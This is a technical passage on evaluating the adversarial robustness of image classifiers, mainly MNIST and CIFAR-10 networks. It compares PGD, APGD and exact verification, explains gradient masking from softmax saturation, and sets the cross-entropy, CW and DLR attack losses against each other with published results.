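On small networks, researchers can compute the closest adversarial example to an image and compare it with the one a gradient attack finds. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 units and for an adversarially trained copy. They targeted each of the nine wrong digits for ten images, which gave 90 cases per network. For each case they found an adversarial example with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative first-order method like PGD, and then used a verification program to search for the closest one possible.

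On the adversarially trained copy, the program finished 81 of the 90 ℓ∞ cases. The average largest pixel change was 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum, and the average improvement was 11.6%. Carlini and colleagues read this as support for the conjecture because a first-order attack came fairly close to the optimum.

But in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the known best answer, gradient descent found it. Random moves before the descent did not help significantly. Gradient descent could therefore reach these optima, but only from starting points that random sampling rarely supplies. Mądry and colleagues could not rule out isolated optima of this kind.

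Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD with an exact search on the whole MNIST test set. Their networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input (off) and pass a positive input through unchanged (on). Once every unit's state is known, the network is linear. The search uses a yes-or-no variable for each unit whose state is uncertain and excludes combinations until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

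The table shows results for one architecture with two convolutional layers, trained separately for each ε by a method that lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. For every image, the search determined whether an adversarial example exists within the allowed region.

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
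| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

At ε = 0.3, PGD missed adversarial examples for 309 of the 10,000 images, and at ε = 0.4 for 976. On a fully connected network trained against PGD at ε = 0.1, it missed them for 71. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail on an image whose closest adversarial example lay near the limit. This fits the earlier result, because if the smallest successful change to an image is 0.29 and the smallest PGD finds is 10% larger, at 0.319, PGD fails at ε = 0.3.

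These results refute the stronger reading of the conjecture, that PGD finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. They do not refute the conjecture as stated, because the exact search is not a first-order attack. The gap may be different on the Madry network, which is larger and was trained differently.

### The Madry network under more steps and restarts

Mądry and colleagues report four PGD results for their MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The table adds later results from two other sources.

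| Steps | Runs per image | Gradients per image, at most | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% | Mądry and colleagues |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% | Mądry and colleagues |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 89.62% | *mnist challenge* |
| 100, tuned | 50 | 5,000 | 89.03% | Gowal and colleagues |
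| 1,000, tuned | 1,800 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | Gowal and colleagues |

In the first four rows, going from 40 to 100 steps lowers accuracy by 1.4 points with one run and by 1.1 points with 20 runs. Going from one run to 20 lowers it by 2.8 points at 40 steps and by 2.5 points at 100 steps. Restarts have the larger effect, but they take 20 times the computation, while the extra steps take only 2.5 times.

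The restart rows also qualify the landscape experiments. At 40 steps, 19 more runs per image broke about 280 more images, which would not have happened if every run on an image ended at an equivalent peak. The small differences between peaks therefore mattered for those images.

The rows from different sources don't match exactly. Accuracy after a single 100-step run is 91.8% in the paper and 92.52% on the *mnist challenge* page, where the results are for the weights that the team first kept secret. Gowal and colleagues attacked the same weights after tuning the loss, the step size and the rule that turns gradients into steps. They lowered accuracy by 0.59 points more than the page's attack with the same number of steps and restarts. Using 360 times as many gradients then lowered it by another 0.82 points.

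Other attacks also test the conjecture. When the page closed to submissions in 2022, the best entry had lowered the network's accuracy to 88.00%. It fooled the network on 162 more images than the page's own PGD with 50 restarts, but only 21 more than the longest run by Gowal and colleagues. A PGD attack that chooses its starting points differently lowered accuracy to 88.13%. On this network, the conjecture holds fairly well for PGD with a very large compute budget, and less well for PGD as most researchers run it. All these attacks could still be missing some of the same images.

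Gowal and colleagues conclude that on this network the number of restarts matters much more than the choice of loss, because the network's outputs do not change smoothly near the test images. On CIFAR-10 networks, which are almost linear near the test images, extra restarts helped little and a different loss helped more.

The likely reason is in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that this layer uses only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes ReLU(ax − b), where x is a pixel's value and a and b are constants, so below the threshold b/a it outputs zero and passes on no gradient. If a pixel's allowed interval contains the threshold, PGD can use that filter only if the random start puts the pixel above it. However, the thresholds alone do not make a network robust. When the team built these features into a network by hand,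 without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

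## Auto-PGD: setting the step size during the attack

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a form of PGD that starts with very large steps and halves the step size when the loss is no longer rising enough. Croce and Hein designed it so that the user only has to choose the number of iterations.

### Three faults in PGD

Croce and Hein find three faults in how PGD moves through the allowed region. Its step size is fixed, and the search isn't adjusted for the total number of iterations or for whether the loss is rising.

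With a fixed step size, PGD is not guaranteed to converge even on a convex problem, and the result depends heavily on the value the user picks. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran PGD once per image on 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, with two settings. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are defences that add a penalty on the logits during training, which takes little extra compute.

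| Training method | Accuracy, 40 steps of 0.01 | Accuracy, 200 steps of about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% |

Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size and the number of steps together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. But the small steps could carry a black or white pixel across its whole interval, so limited reach can't be the main problem. More likely, the loss surfaces of the two penalised networks contain many local maxima, where small steps get stuck. With 10,000 restarts, the larger steps reduced both networks' accuracy to 5% or less.

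Steps that are too small can even make PGD weaker than FGSM, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports for classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data. PGD with steps of 0.01 did worse than FGSM, which reaches the perturbation limit in a single step. PGD did better than FGSM only when its steps were 0.05 or larger.

With a fixed step size, the loss soon levels off, so extra iterations add little. Extremely small steps are an exception, but Croce and Hein found they did not give better results. A PGD run with 1,000 iterations also starts the same way as one with 50, although it has enough iterations to search more widely first.

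An attacker can instead plan the step sizes in advance. Gowal and colleagues usually start tuning with a step of 0.1 and cut it tenfold halfway through the run and again after three quarters. In a run of 100 steps, the step size is 0.1 for 50 steps, 0.01 for 25 and 0.001 for the last 25. This schedule depends on the budget, but it cuts the step even if the loss is still rising quickly. APGD fixes in advance only the points at which it may reduce the step, and whether it does so at each point depends on the progress of the run.

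### A single APGD step

The first step size is η = 2ε, which is 0.6 at ε = 0.3. This is the full width of a mid-grey pixel's allowed interval. At each iteration, APGD computes the gradient g at the current image x^(k) and makes two updates:

z = clip(x^(k) + η sign(g))

x^(k+1) = clip(x^(k) + 0.75 (z − x^(k)) + 0.25 (x^(k) − x^(k−1)))

Here "clip" projects each pixel onto its allowed interval. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, a term called momentum. In the first iteration there is no previous move, so APGD takes the full PGD step.

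Take a pixel with original value 0.5 and allowed interval [0.2, 0.8]. Suppose its value was 0.4 one iteration ago and is 0.5 now, and its gradient is negative. The PGD step would lead to −0.1, which the projection turns into 0.2. APGD then sets the pixel to

0.5 + 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.5) + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.30

Without momentum, a step of 0.6 moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its interval, and if the gradient changes sign, the next step moves the pixel to the other end. Croce and Hein add the momentum term so that earlier moves still have some influence while the steps are this large. If the pixel's gradient stays negative, the next update gives 0.3 − 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.175, which is below the lower limit, so the second projection moves the pixel to 0.2.

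### When APGD halves the step

APGD considers a smaller step only at fixed checkpoints. For a budget of N iterations, checkpoint j falls at iteration p_j N, rounded up, where

p_0 = 0, p_1 = 0.22

p_(j+1) = p_j + max(p_j − p_(j−1) − 0.03, 0.06)

The first period takes 22% of the budget. Each later period is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%.

At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

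- **Too few rises:** fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- **No new best:** APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then.

The table gives the schedule for 100 iterations at ε = 0.3. The first period has 22 steps, and 75% of 22 is 16.5, so APGD halves the step size if fewer than 17 of them raise the loss. The last column gives the step size after each checkpoint, assuming APGD halves it there and at every earlier checkpoint.

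| Checkpoint | Steps in the period | Rises needed | Smallest possible step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 0.3 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 0.075 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 0.0375 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.0188 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.0094 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.0047 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0023 |

Counting rises alone would miss a run that cycles. Suppose the loss repeatedly climbs from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, then drops back to 1.0. Three out of four steps raise the loss, which meets the 75% requirement, but the best loss stays at 1.3, so the "no new best" condition detects the cycle.

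After halving the step size, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss found so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best candidate. Otherwise, APGD continues from the current image, even if an earlier one had a higher loss.

Software implementations differ slightly from the published rule. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, halves the step size even when exactly 75% of the steps raised the loss. In a run of 100 iterations, this matters only at iteration 57, where Torchattacks requires 13 rises out of 16 to avoid halving and the published rule requires 12. The library applies the rule to each image separately, so images in the same batch can have different step sizes. It also stores misclassified images separately from the image with the highest loss, because an image with a high cross-entropy loss can still be classified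 correctly.

### A sample run

This invented run on one image uses 100 iterations and ε = 0.3. The table covers the first four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Step size before | Steps that raised the loss | Best loss so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.6 | 12 of 22 | 0.90 | halve to 0.3 |
| 41 | 0.3 | 16 of 19 | 1.40 | keep 0.3 |
| 57 | 0.3 | 13 of 16 | 1.40 | halve to 0.15 |
| 70 | 0.15 | 11 of 13 | 1.65 | keep 0.15 |

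Suppose that by iteration 22 only 12 steps have raised the loss, fewer than the required 17, and that the loss is now 0.70, down from a high of 0.90 at iteration 15. APGD then halves the step size and goes back to the image from iteration 15.

By iteration 41, 16 of the 19 new steps have raised the loss and the best value has grown to 1.40, so APGD keeps the step at 0.3. In the next period, the loss again rises often enough, but never above 1.40. Because APGD did not halve the step at iteration 41, the "no new best" condition applies at iteration 57, and APGD halves the step to 0.15. If APGD had halved the step at iteration 41, it would have kept the new size at iteration 57.

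Halving the step size from 0.6 to 0.3 hardly affects most MNIST pixels, because a step of 0.3 can still move a black or white pixel across its whole interval. For these pixels, the main change at the first halving is that the attack returns to the best image found so far. The steps become shorter than the interval only at the second halving, to 0.15.

### Early exploration and late refinement

Large steps move the image quickly through the allowed region but often overshoot and lower the loss. Small steps raise the loss more often, though by less each time, and keep the image close to its starting point. APGD therefore begins with a long period of large steps and checks progress more often later. Croce and Hein cite the success of random restarts in PGD as evidence that searching the whole region is worthwhile.

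The first period grows with the iteration budget, ending at iteration 11 in a run of 50, 22 in a run of 100 and 220 in a run of 1,000. All three runs have eight checkpoints and can halve the step at most eight times, so a larger budget gives APGD more iterations at each step size but does not make the final steps smaller.

At iteration 50, the 50-iteration run has finished its schedule, while the 1,000-iteration run is still taking steps of 0.6. The longer run usually has the lower loss at that point because it has not started refining its best image. Its final loss is higher because it refines the best of more candidates and has more iterations in which to do so.

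Croce and Hein observed this pattern on the Madry network, on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and on the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked 1,000 test images per network, using APGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. They also ran PGD with the same momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss at every budget and almost always reduced robust accuracy further. Without momentum, PGD reached much lower losses on MNIST.

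The schedule allows little exploration when the iteration budget is very small. Torchattacks runs 10 iterations by default, and its rounding puts the first checkpoint after two steps and another after every further step. From the third step on, Torchattacks halves the step size after any single step that fails to raise the loss. The default attack is therefore much weaker than the one Croce and Hein tested with 100 iterations.

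Moderate cuts in the number of steps seem to do less harm. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced the attack from 100 steps to 40 to save computation, arguing that attacks often break vulnerable images early. Its reported accuracies are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, but that gap also reflects other savings, such as leaving out one of the leaderboard's attacks.

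### Step sizes compared on MNIST

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the full MNIST test set at ε = 0.3. The six versions used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack maximised the cross-entropy loss for 100 iterations with 5 restarts, or about 500 gradients per image. The table shows robust accuracy on four of the nine networks they tested. The last column is for a defence that Taghanaki and colleagues published in 2019.

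| Attack | Madry network | Wong and colleagues | TRADES | Taghanaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step ε/10 | 90.75% | 87.16% | 94.07% | 20.61% |
| PGD, step ε/4 | 90.88% | 87.40% | 94.10% | 20.27% |
| PGD, step 2ε | 91.97% | 90.19% | 95.27% | 20.23% |
| PGD with momentum, step ε/10 | 90.37% | 86.51% | 93.97% | 20.56% |
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 90.29% | 86.30% | 93.80% | 20.27% |
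| PGD with momentum, step 2ε | 91.03% | 87.23% | 94.32% | 20.43% |
| APGD | 89.40% | 84.74% | 93.14% | 23.83% |

APGD lowers the Madry network's accuracy 0.89 points further than the best PGD version does, a difference of 89 test images. Adding momentum to PGD lowers its best result from 90.75% to 90.29% accuracy, which accounts for about a third of APGD's advantage over plain PGD. The rest presumably comes from the changing step size and the returns to the best image found so far. On the network of Wong and colleagues, who proposed the random start for FGSM training, APGD beats the best PGD version by 1.56 points.

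The practical difference is larger than these margins, because they compare APGD with the best of six PGD versions. An evaluator who runs only one version doesn't know whether it is the best. On the network of Wong and colleagues, an evaluator who ran only plain PGD with a step of 2ε would report 90.19%, 5.45 points above the APGD result.

APGD also needs fewer restarts to reach a given accuracy. The *mnist challenge* page lists 89.62% for PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts on the Madry network, and APGD reaches a slightly lower accuracy with about a tenth of the gradients. APGD still depends on its starting point. A single run leaves accuracy at 90.57%, and the other four runs find adversarial examples for another 117 images.

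APGD did best on seven of the nine MNIST networks, tied with PGD on one and lost on one. The wider comparison covers 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, most of them for CIFAR-10. The best fixed-step attack overall, which used momentum and a step of ε/4, reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, while APGD reduced it to 54.00%. Step size matters much less under an ℓ2 limit. On five CIFAR-10 networks trained for that limit, all seven attacks gave results within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

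### Changing the search direction

Other researchers have kept APGD's step-size rule and changed the direction of the steps. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, proposed the Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG). It replaces the gradient g with

s^(k) = g^(k) + β s^(k−1)

and takes the sign of s. The number β depends on how the gradient changed since the previous step. Both attacks combine new and old information, but APGD always gives the previous move the same weight, whereas ACG recalculates β at every iteration.

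Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both attacks maximised the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. ACG broke more images on all but one network. On about three quarters of the networks, a single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs, and the two attacks took nearly the same time per run. The gains were small. On the 17 CIFAR-100 networks, ACG's success rate after five runs ranged from 0.21 percentage points below APGD's to 1.01 points above it.

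In these tests, APGD's success rate rose quickly but almost stopped rising early in the run, while ACG's was still rising at the end. APGD therefore seems to solve the budget problem only partly. Its loss can keep growing with more iterations, but a higher loss on images that are already misclassified does not lower robust accuracy. Yamamura and colleagues attribute ACG's advantage to a more varied search, in which the image moves farther and the leading wrong class changes more often. They did not test MNIST, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would carry over.

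The exact checkpoint constants appear to matter less than the direction. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used an automatic search to choose new constants for ACG, which move the first checkpoint in a 100-iteration run from iteration 22 to 43. Robust accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 points across five networks and two losses. Newer work still uses the step-size rule. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) changes only the losses and the initialisation of APGD.

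### Where fixed steps beat APGD

With the cross-entropy loss, at least one version of PGD beat APGD on 11 of the 43 networks. On six of them the gap was larger than one percentage point, and the best attack each time was plain PGD with a very large step of 2ε. One of the six was a CIFAR-10 network by Zhang and Xu, whose accuracy was 71.69% under PGD with steps of ε/10, 62.52% under PGD with steps of 2ε, and 69.36% under APGD.

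Steps of 2ε did badly on most other networks, so Croce and Hein take the success of these steps here as a sign of gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. When the gradient is unreliable, following it in small steps gains little, and repeated jumps across the whole allowed region work better because they amount to what Croce and Hein call an "informed random search". APGD begins with the same large steps but is likely to halve them at the first checkpoint, because such jumps often lower the loss.

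This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 networks better than the one MNIST network on which APGD did worse than PGD, which came from Taghanaki and colleagues. All six PGD versions left that network with an accuracy between 20.23% and 20.61%, so step size made almost no difference. The large step was best by only 0.04 points, and APGD did 3.6 points worse than that. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the DLR loss, all seven attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so the main obstacle was the loss.

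## Gradient masking and the DLR loss

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker, so FGSM, PGD and APGD fail on images that other attacks could break. An evaluator who relies on these three attacks overstates the model's robustness. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss fixes one form of masking, in which the network is so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. It does not help when masking comes from randomness or from a discontinuous or very rough network.

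### Where masking comes from

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The papers proposing them claimed, without proof, that the defences resisted white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Masking has three main sources:

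- Saturated outputs. When the softmax gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat, and computer arithmetic can round its gradient to zero.
- Discontinuous or rough functions. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels before classifying the image, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Very long computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times, can also make gradients vanish or explode.
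- Randomness. If the network or its input changes at random from one run to the next, a gradient from a single run may be a poor estimate of the average gradient.

Athalye and colleagues use slightly different categories. Their term "shattered gradients" covers any gradient that is missing or wrong, whether because of numerical problems or because the function has no usable derivatives.

Switching to DLR changes only the last step of the computation, from the logits to the loss, so it can restore a gradient lost in the softmax but not one lost between the pixels and the logits. The other forms of masking therefore need different attacks.

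Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence masks its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

The adversarially trained maxout network from the FGSM section came close to showing the second sign of gradient masking. A masked network may show none of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, although they tested only the CIFAR-10 version.

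### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −z_y + ln(exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_9))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any logit z_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the probability p_i. The term −z_y adds −1 for the correct class. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + the sum of p_i ∇z_i over all wrong classes i

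Each class's logit gradient therefore has a weight, which is negative for the correct class and positive for every wrong class. The weights sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, and they all approach zero as p_y approaches 1.

A three-class classifier might output logits of 12, 9 and 4, where the first class is correct. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 doesn't change the decision, because the first logit remains the highest. The table shows the weights a computer gets in single precision, the usual 32-bit number format.

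| Scale | Logits | Weight of the correct class | Weight of the runner-up | Weight of the last class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 9, 4 | −0.0477 | 0.0474 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 120, 90, 40 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 100 | 1200, 900, 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At scale 10, the correct class has probability 1 − 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The largest single-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds the probability to 1, and the weight p_y − 1 becomes exactly 0. The wrong classes keep their tiny weights because single precision can represent numbers that close to 0. The gradient still shows how to raise the runner-up's logit, but not how to lower the correct class's logit.

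At scale 100, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives about e⁻¹⁰³·³ as the point at which single precision rounds to zero. Every weight in the gradient is therefore zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a signed step does not change the image. FGSM returns the original image. PGD returns its random starting point after any number of steps, and restarts only try more random points.

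The threshold depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic it is about e⁻¹⁶·⁶, so the whole gradient in this example is already zero at scale 10. In 64-bit arithmetic it is about e⁻⁷⁴⁴, so the runner-up still has a nonzero weight at scale 100.

This gradient is useless only because of rounding. The exact weights at scale 100 are about −5 × 10⁻¹³¹ for the correct class and +5 × 10⁻¹³¹ for the runner-up, and their signs would be as useful to an attacker as the signs of larger numbers. A defender can block PGD on the cross-entropy loss by multiplying the logits by 100, which doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. A training method that drives the logits far apart can do the same by accident.

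### The CW loss

The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one:

CW = max over i ≠ y of z_i, minus z_y

The CW loss is positive when the image is misclassified. In the example it is 9 − 12 = −3. Its gradient gives the runner-up a weight of +1 and the correct class a weight of −1, with no exponentials or probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies the gradient with respect to the image by 100, but the signs stay the same, so PGD takes the same steps. The CW loss therefore avoids softmax saturation even without DLR.

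The CW loss also avoids the fault noted in the first section, that the cross-entropy loss can rise without the label becoming wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a linear classifier, three classes and a two-dimensional input, which the attacker may shift by a Euclidean distance of 0.8. The shift that maximises the cross-entropy loss, (0, 0.8), leaves the label correct, so even a perfect optimiser of that loss would fail. Maximising the difference between the logits instead gives a shift of about (0.57, 0.57), which makes the label wrong.

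Croce and Hein object that the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The rescaling would have to push the logits or their gradients outside the range of the number format, which is much harder to do unnoticed than saturating a softmax.

### The DLR loss

DLR divides the CW loss by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. If z_(1), z_(2) and so on are the logits in descending order,

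DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

APGD-DLR is APGD with this loss in place of cross-entropy. In the example, DLR is −(12 − 9) / (12 − 4) = −3/8 = −0.375. Multiplying the logits by 10 or 100 gives −30/80 or −300/800, which both equal −0.375. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves DLR unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences. Like DLR, the classifier's decision stays the same when every logit is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number.

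For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes that CW and DLR are negative exactly when the classification is correct, if a tie counts as an error. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, since the first section showed that an image with a cross-entropy between log 2 and log 10 may be classified correctly or incorrectly. DLR is undefined when the three highest logits are equal, because its denominator is zero, and the same paper sets the loss to 0 in that case.

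The effect of the denominator is easiest to see in the weights. Let a be the correct class's lead over the runner-up and b its lead over the third class, so that DLR = −a/b. The gradient then gives these weights:

| Class | Weight | Value for logits 12, 9 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| correct class | −(b − a)/b² | −0.078 |
| runner-up | 1/b | +0.125 |
| third class | −a/b² | −0.047 |

An attack on DLR therefore raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the correct class's, as an attack on CW does, but it also lowers the third class's. Raising the runner-up from 9 to 10 increases the loss from −0.375 to −0.25. Lowering the third class from 4 to 2 instead increases it to −0.3. Croce and Hein intend this to favour images where one wrong class has a logit close to the correct class's and the other wrong classes are well below both.

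Because of this bias, an attack that maximizes DLR can take steps that bring it no closer to a wrong label. With logits 12, 8 and −4, DLR is −4/16 = −0.25, which is better for the attacker than the original −0.375, although the correct class now leads by 4 instead of 3. With logits 12, 9 and 9, the correct class has zero weight in the gradient, and the first step only separates the two wrong classes. Any rise in the CW loss, by contrast, narrows the correct class's lead.

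The DLR loss is positive once the image is misclassified. It is between 0 and 1 when the correct class has the second-highest logit, equal to 1 when that class has the third-highest, and greater than 1 when that class ranks lower.

DLR needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit. With two classes, dividing by the gap between the two logits instead would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image and +1 for every misclassified one, leaving no gradient to follow. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers that sort the bubbles on ballot papers into blank and filled, and uses only the numerator of DLR, which is the CW loss.

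### The targeted DLR loss

To aim at a chosen wrong class t, Croce and Hein change both parts of the ratio:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The numerator now compares the correct class with the target, which need not be the runner-up. The denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so this version needs at least four classes.

The old denominator would fail when the target is the third-ranked class. Suppose the logits are 12, 9, 4 and 2, and the attacker targets the class with logit 4. The numerator and the old denominator would both be 12 − 4 = 8, so the loss would stay at −1 as long as the ranking held. With the new denominator, the loss is −8 / (12 − 3) = −0.89, and raising the target's logit increases it.

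APGD-DLR-T runs APGD on this loss against several target classes in turn and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. Croce and Hein target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which for MNIST's ten digits means every wrong class.

### Testing the mechanism by rescaling

Croce and Hein tested the effect of saturation on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing the logits doesn't change the predicted class, so the four versions are equally robust.

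With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, with the same network, attack and loss. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the mechanism. It doesn't isolate rounding completely, because smaller logits also spread the gradient's weight over more wrong classes, but a change in weighting alone would not explain why nearly all the entries were originally zero.

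Other results on the same network fit this explanation. The network classifies 81.30% of clean test images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked it with six versions of PGD and with APGD, all using the cross-entropy loss, 100 iterations and 5 restarts. Each of the seven attacks reduced accuracy to 78.94%. Step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε made no difference, as one would expect if the image hardly moved from its random start. PGD on the CW loss, with momentum and a step size of ε/4, reduced accuracy to 40.21%.

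Yu and colleagues modified cross-entropy in a 2023 loss called MIFPE. It divides all the logits by the gap between the two highest before computing the cross-entropy, and treats that gap as a constant when taking the gradient. Logits of 12, 9 and 4 become 4, 3 and 1.33, and multiplying the original logits by any positive constant gives the same result. If the correct class has the highest logit, its probability is about 0.70, far from saturation. On Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.15% with MIFPE.

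DLR did worse than either of these repairs. In the same test by Yu and colleagues, it left 45.10% accuracy, compared with 40.07% for CW. Results with DLR also depended heavily on the step size. In Croce and Hein's tests, plain PGD with DLR left 57.45% accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 44.62% with steps of 2ε. So on the network that best demonstrates the problem with cross-entropy, the simpler CW loss solves it better than DLR.

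### Comparing the losses on MNIST

The clearest MNIST results come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein propose as a minimal test for new defences. It includes a single run of APGD on cross-entropy (APGD-CE) and nine runs of APGD-DLR-T, each with 100 iterations. These are the results for three networks at ε = 0.3:

| Network | Clean images | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR-T |
|---|---|---|---|
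| Taghanaki and colleagues | 98.86% | 30.50% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 99.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% |
| Madry network | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% |

Taghanaki and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 64.25%, but APGD-DLR-T found an adversarial example for every image. On the MNIST network of Atzmon and colleagues, APGD-CE found adversarial examples for only 25 of the 10,000 images, while APGD-DLR-T found them for 519. On the Madry network, the two attacks left the same accuracy, although APGD-DLR-T computed up to nine times as many gradients. This equal accuracy suggests that saturation does not protect the network's remaining images.

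That table uses unequal budgets and omits the CW loss. Croce and Hein also ran PGD with all three losses on the same budget of 100 iterations and 5 restarts. The next table gives the results for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best across their 43 networks.

| Network | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 20.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
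| Atzmon and colleagues | 98.83% | 93.74% | 93.95% |
| Madry network | 90.29% | 90.30% | 90.51% |
| Wong and colleagues | 86.30% | 86.62% | 86.87% |
| TRADES | 93.80% | 94.04% | 94.50% |

CW was as strong as DLR on the first network and stronger on the other four. It was also stronger, by 0.19 to 0.33 points, on the four other MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. The large gains over cross-entropy on the first two networks therefore come from dropping the softmax, which both losses do, and DLR's denominator adds nothing to them. CW's success without that denominator is also consistent with saturation as the cause, though nobody seems to have repeated the rescaling test on these two MNIST networks.

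Where cross-entropy works, it is a slightly stronger attack loss than DLR. On the Mądry network, APGD with five restarts leaves 89.40% accuracy with cross-entropy and 89.75% with DLR. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern using PGD with 100 steps of gradually decreasing size. Their table covers five MNIST networks, but one row is labelled as Mądry and colleagues' network and gives the clean accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network, so it is best excluded. On the other four, DLR left between 0.16 and 0.80 points more accuracy than cross-entropy, and CW fell in between.

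### What DLR adds to CW

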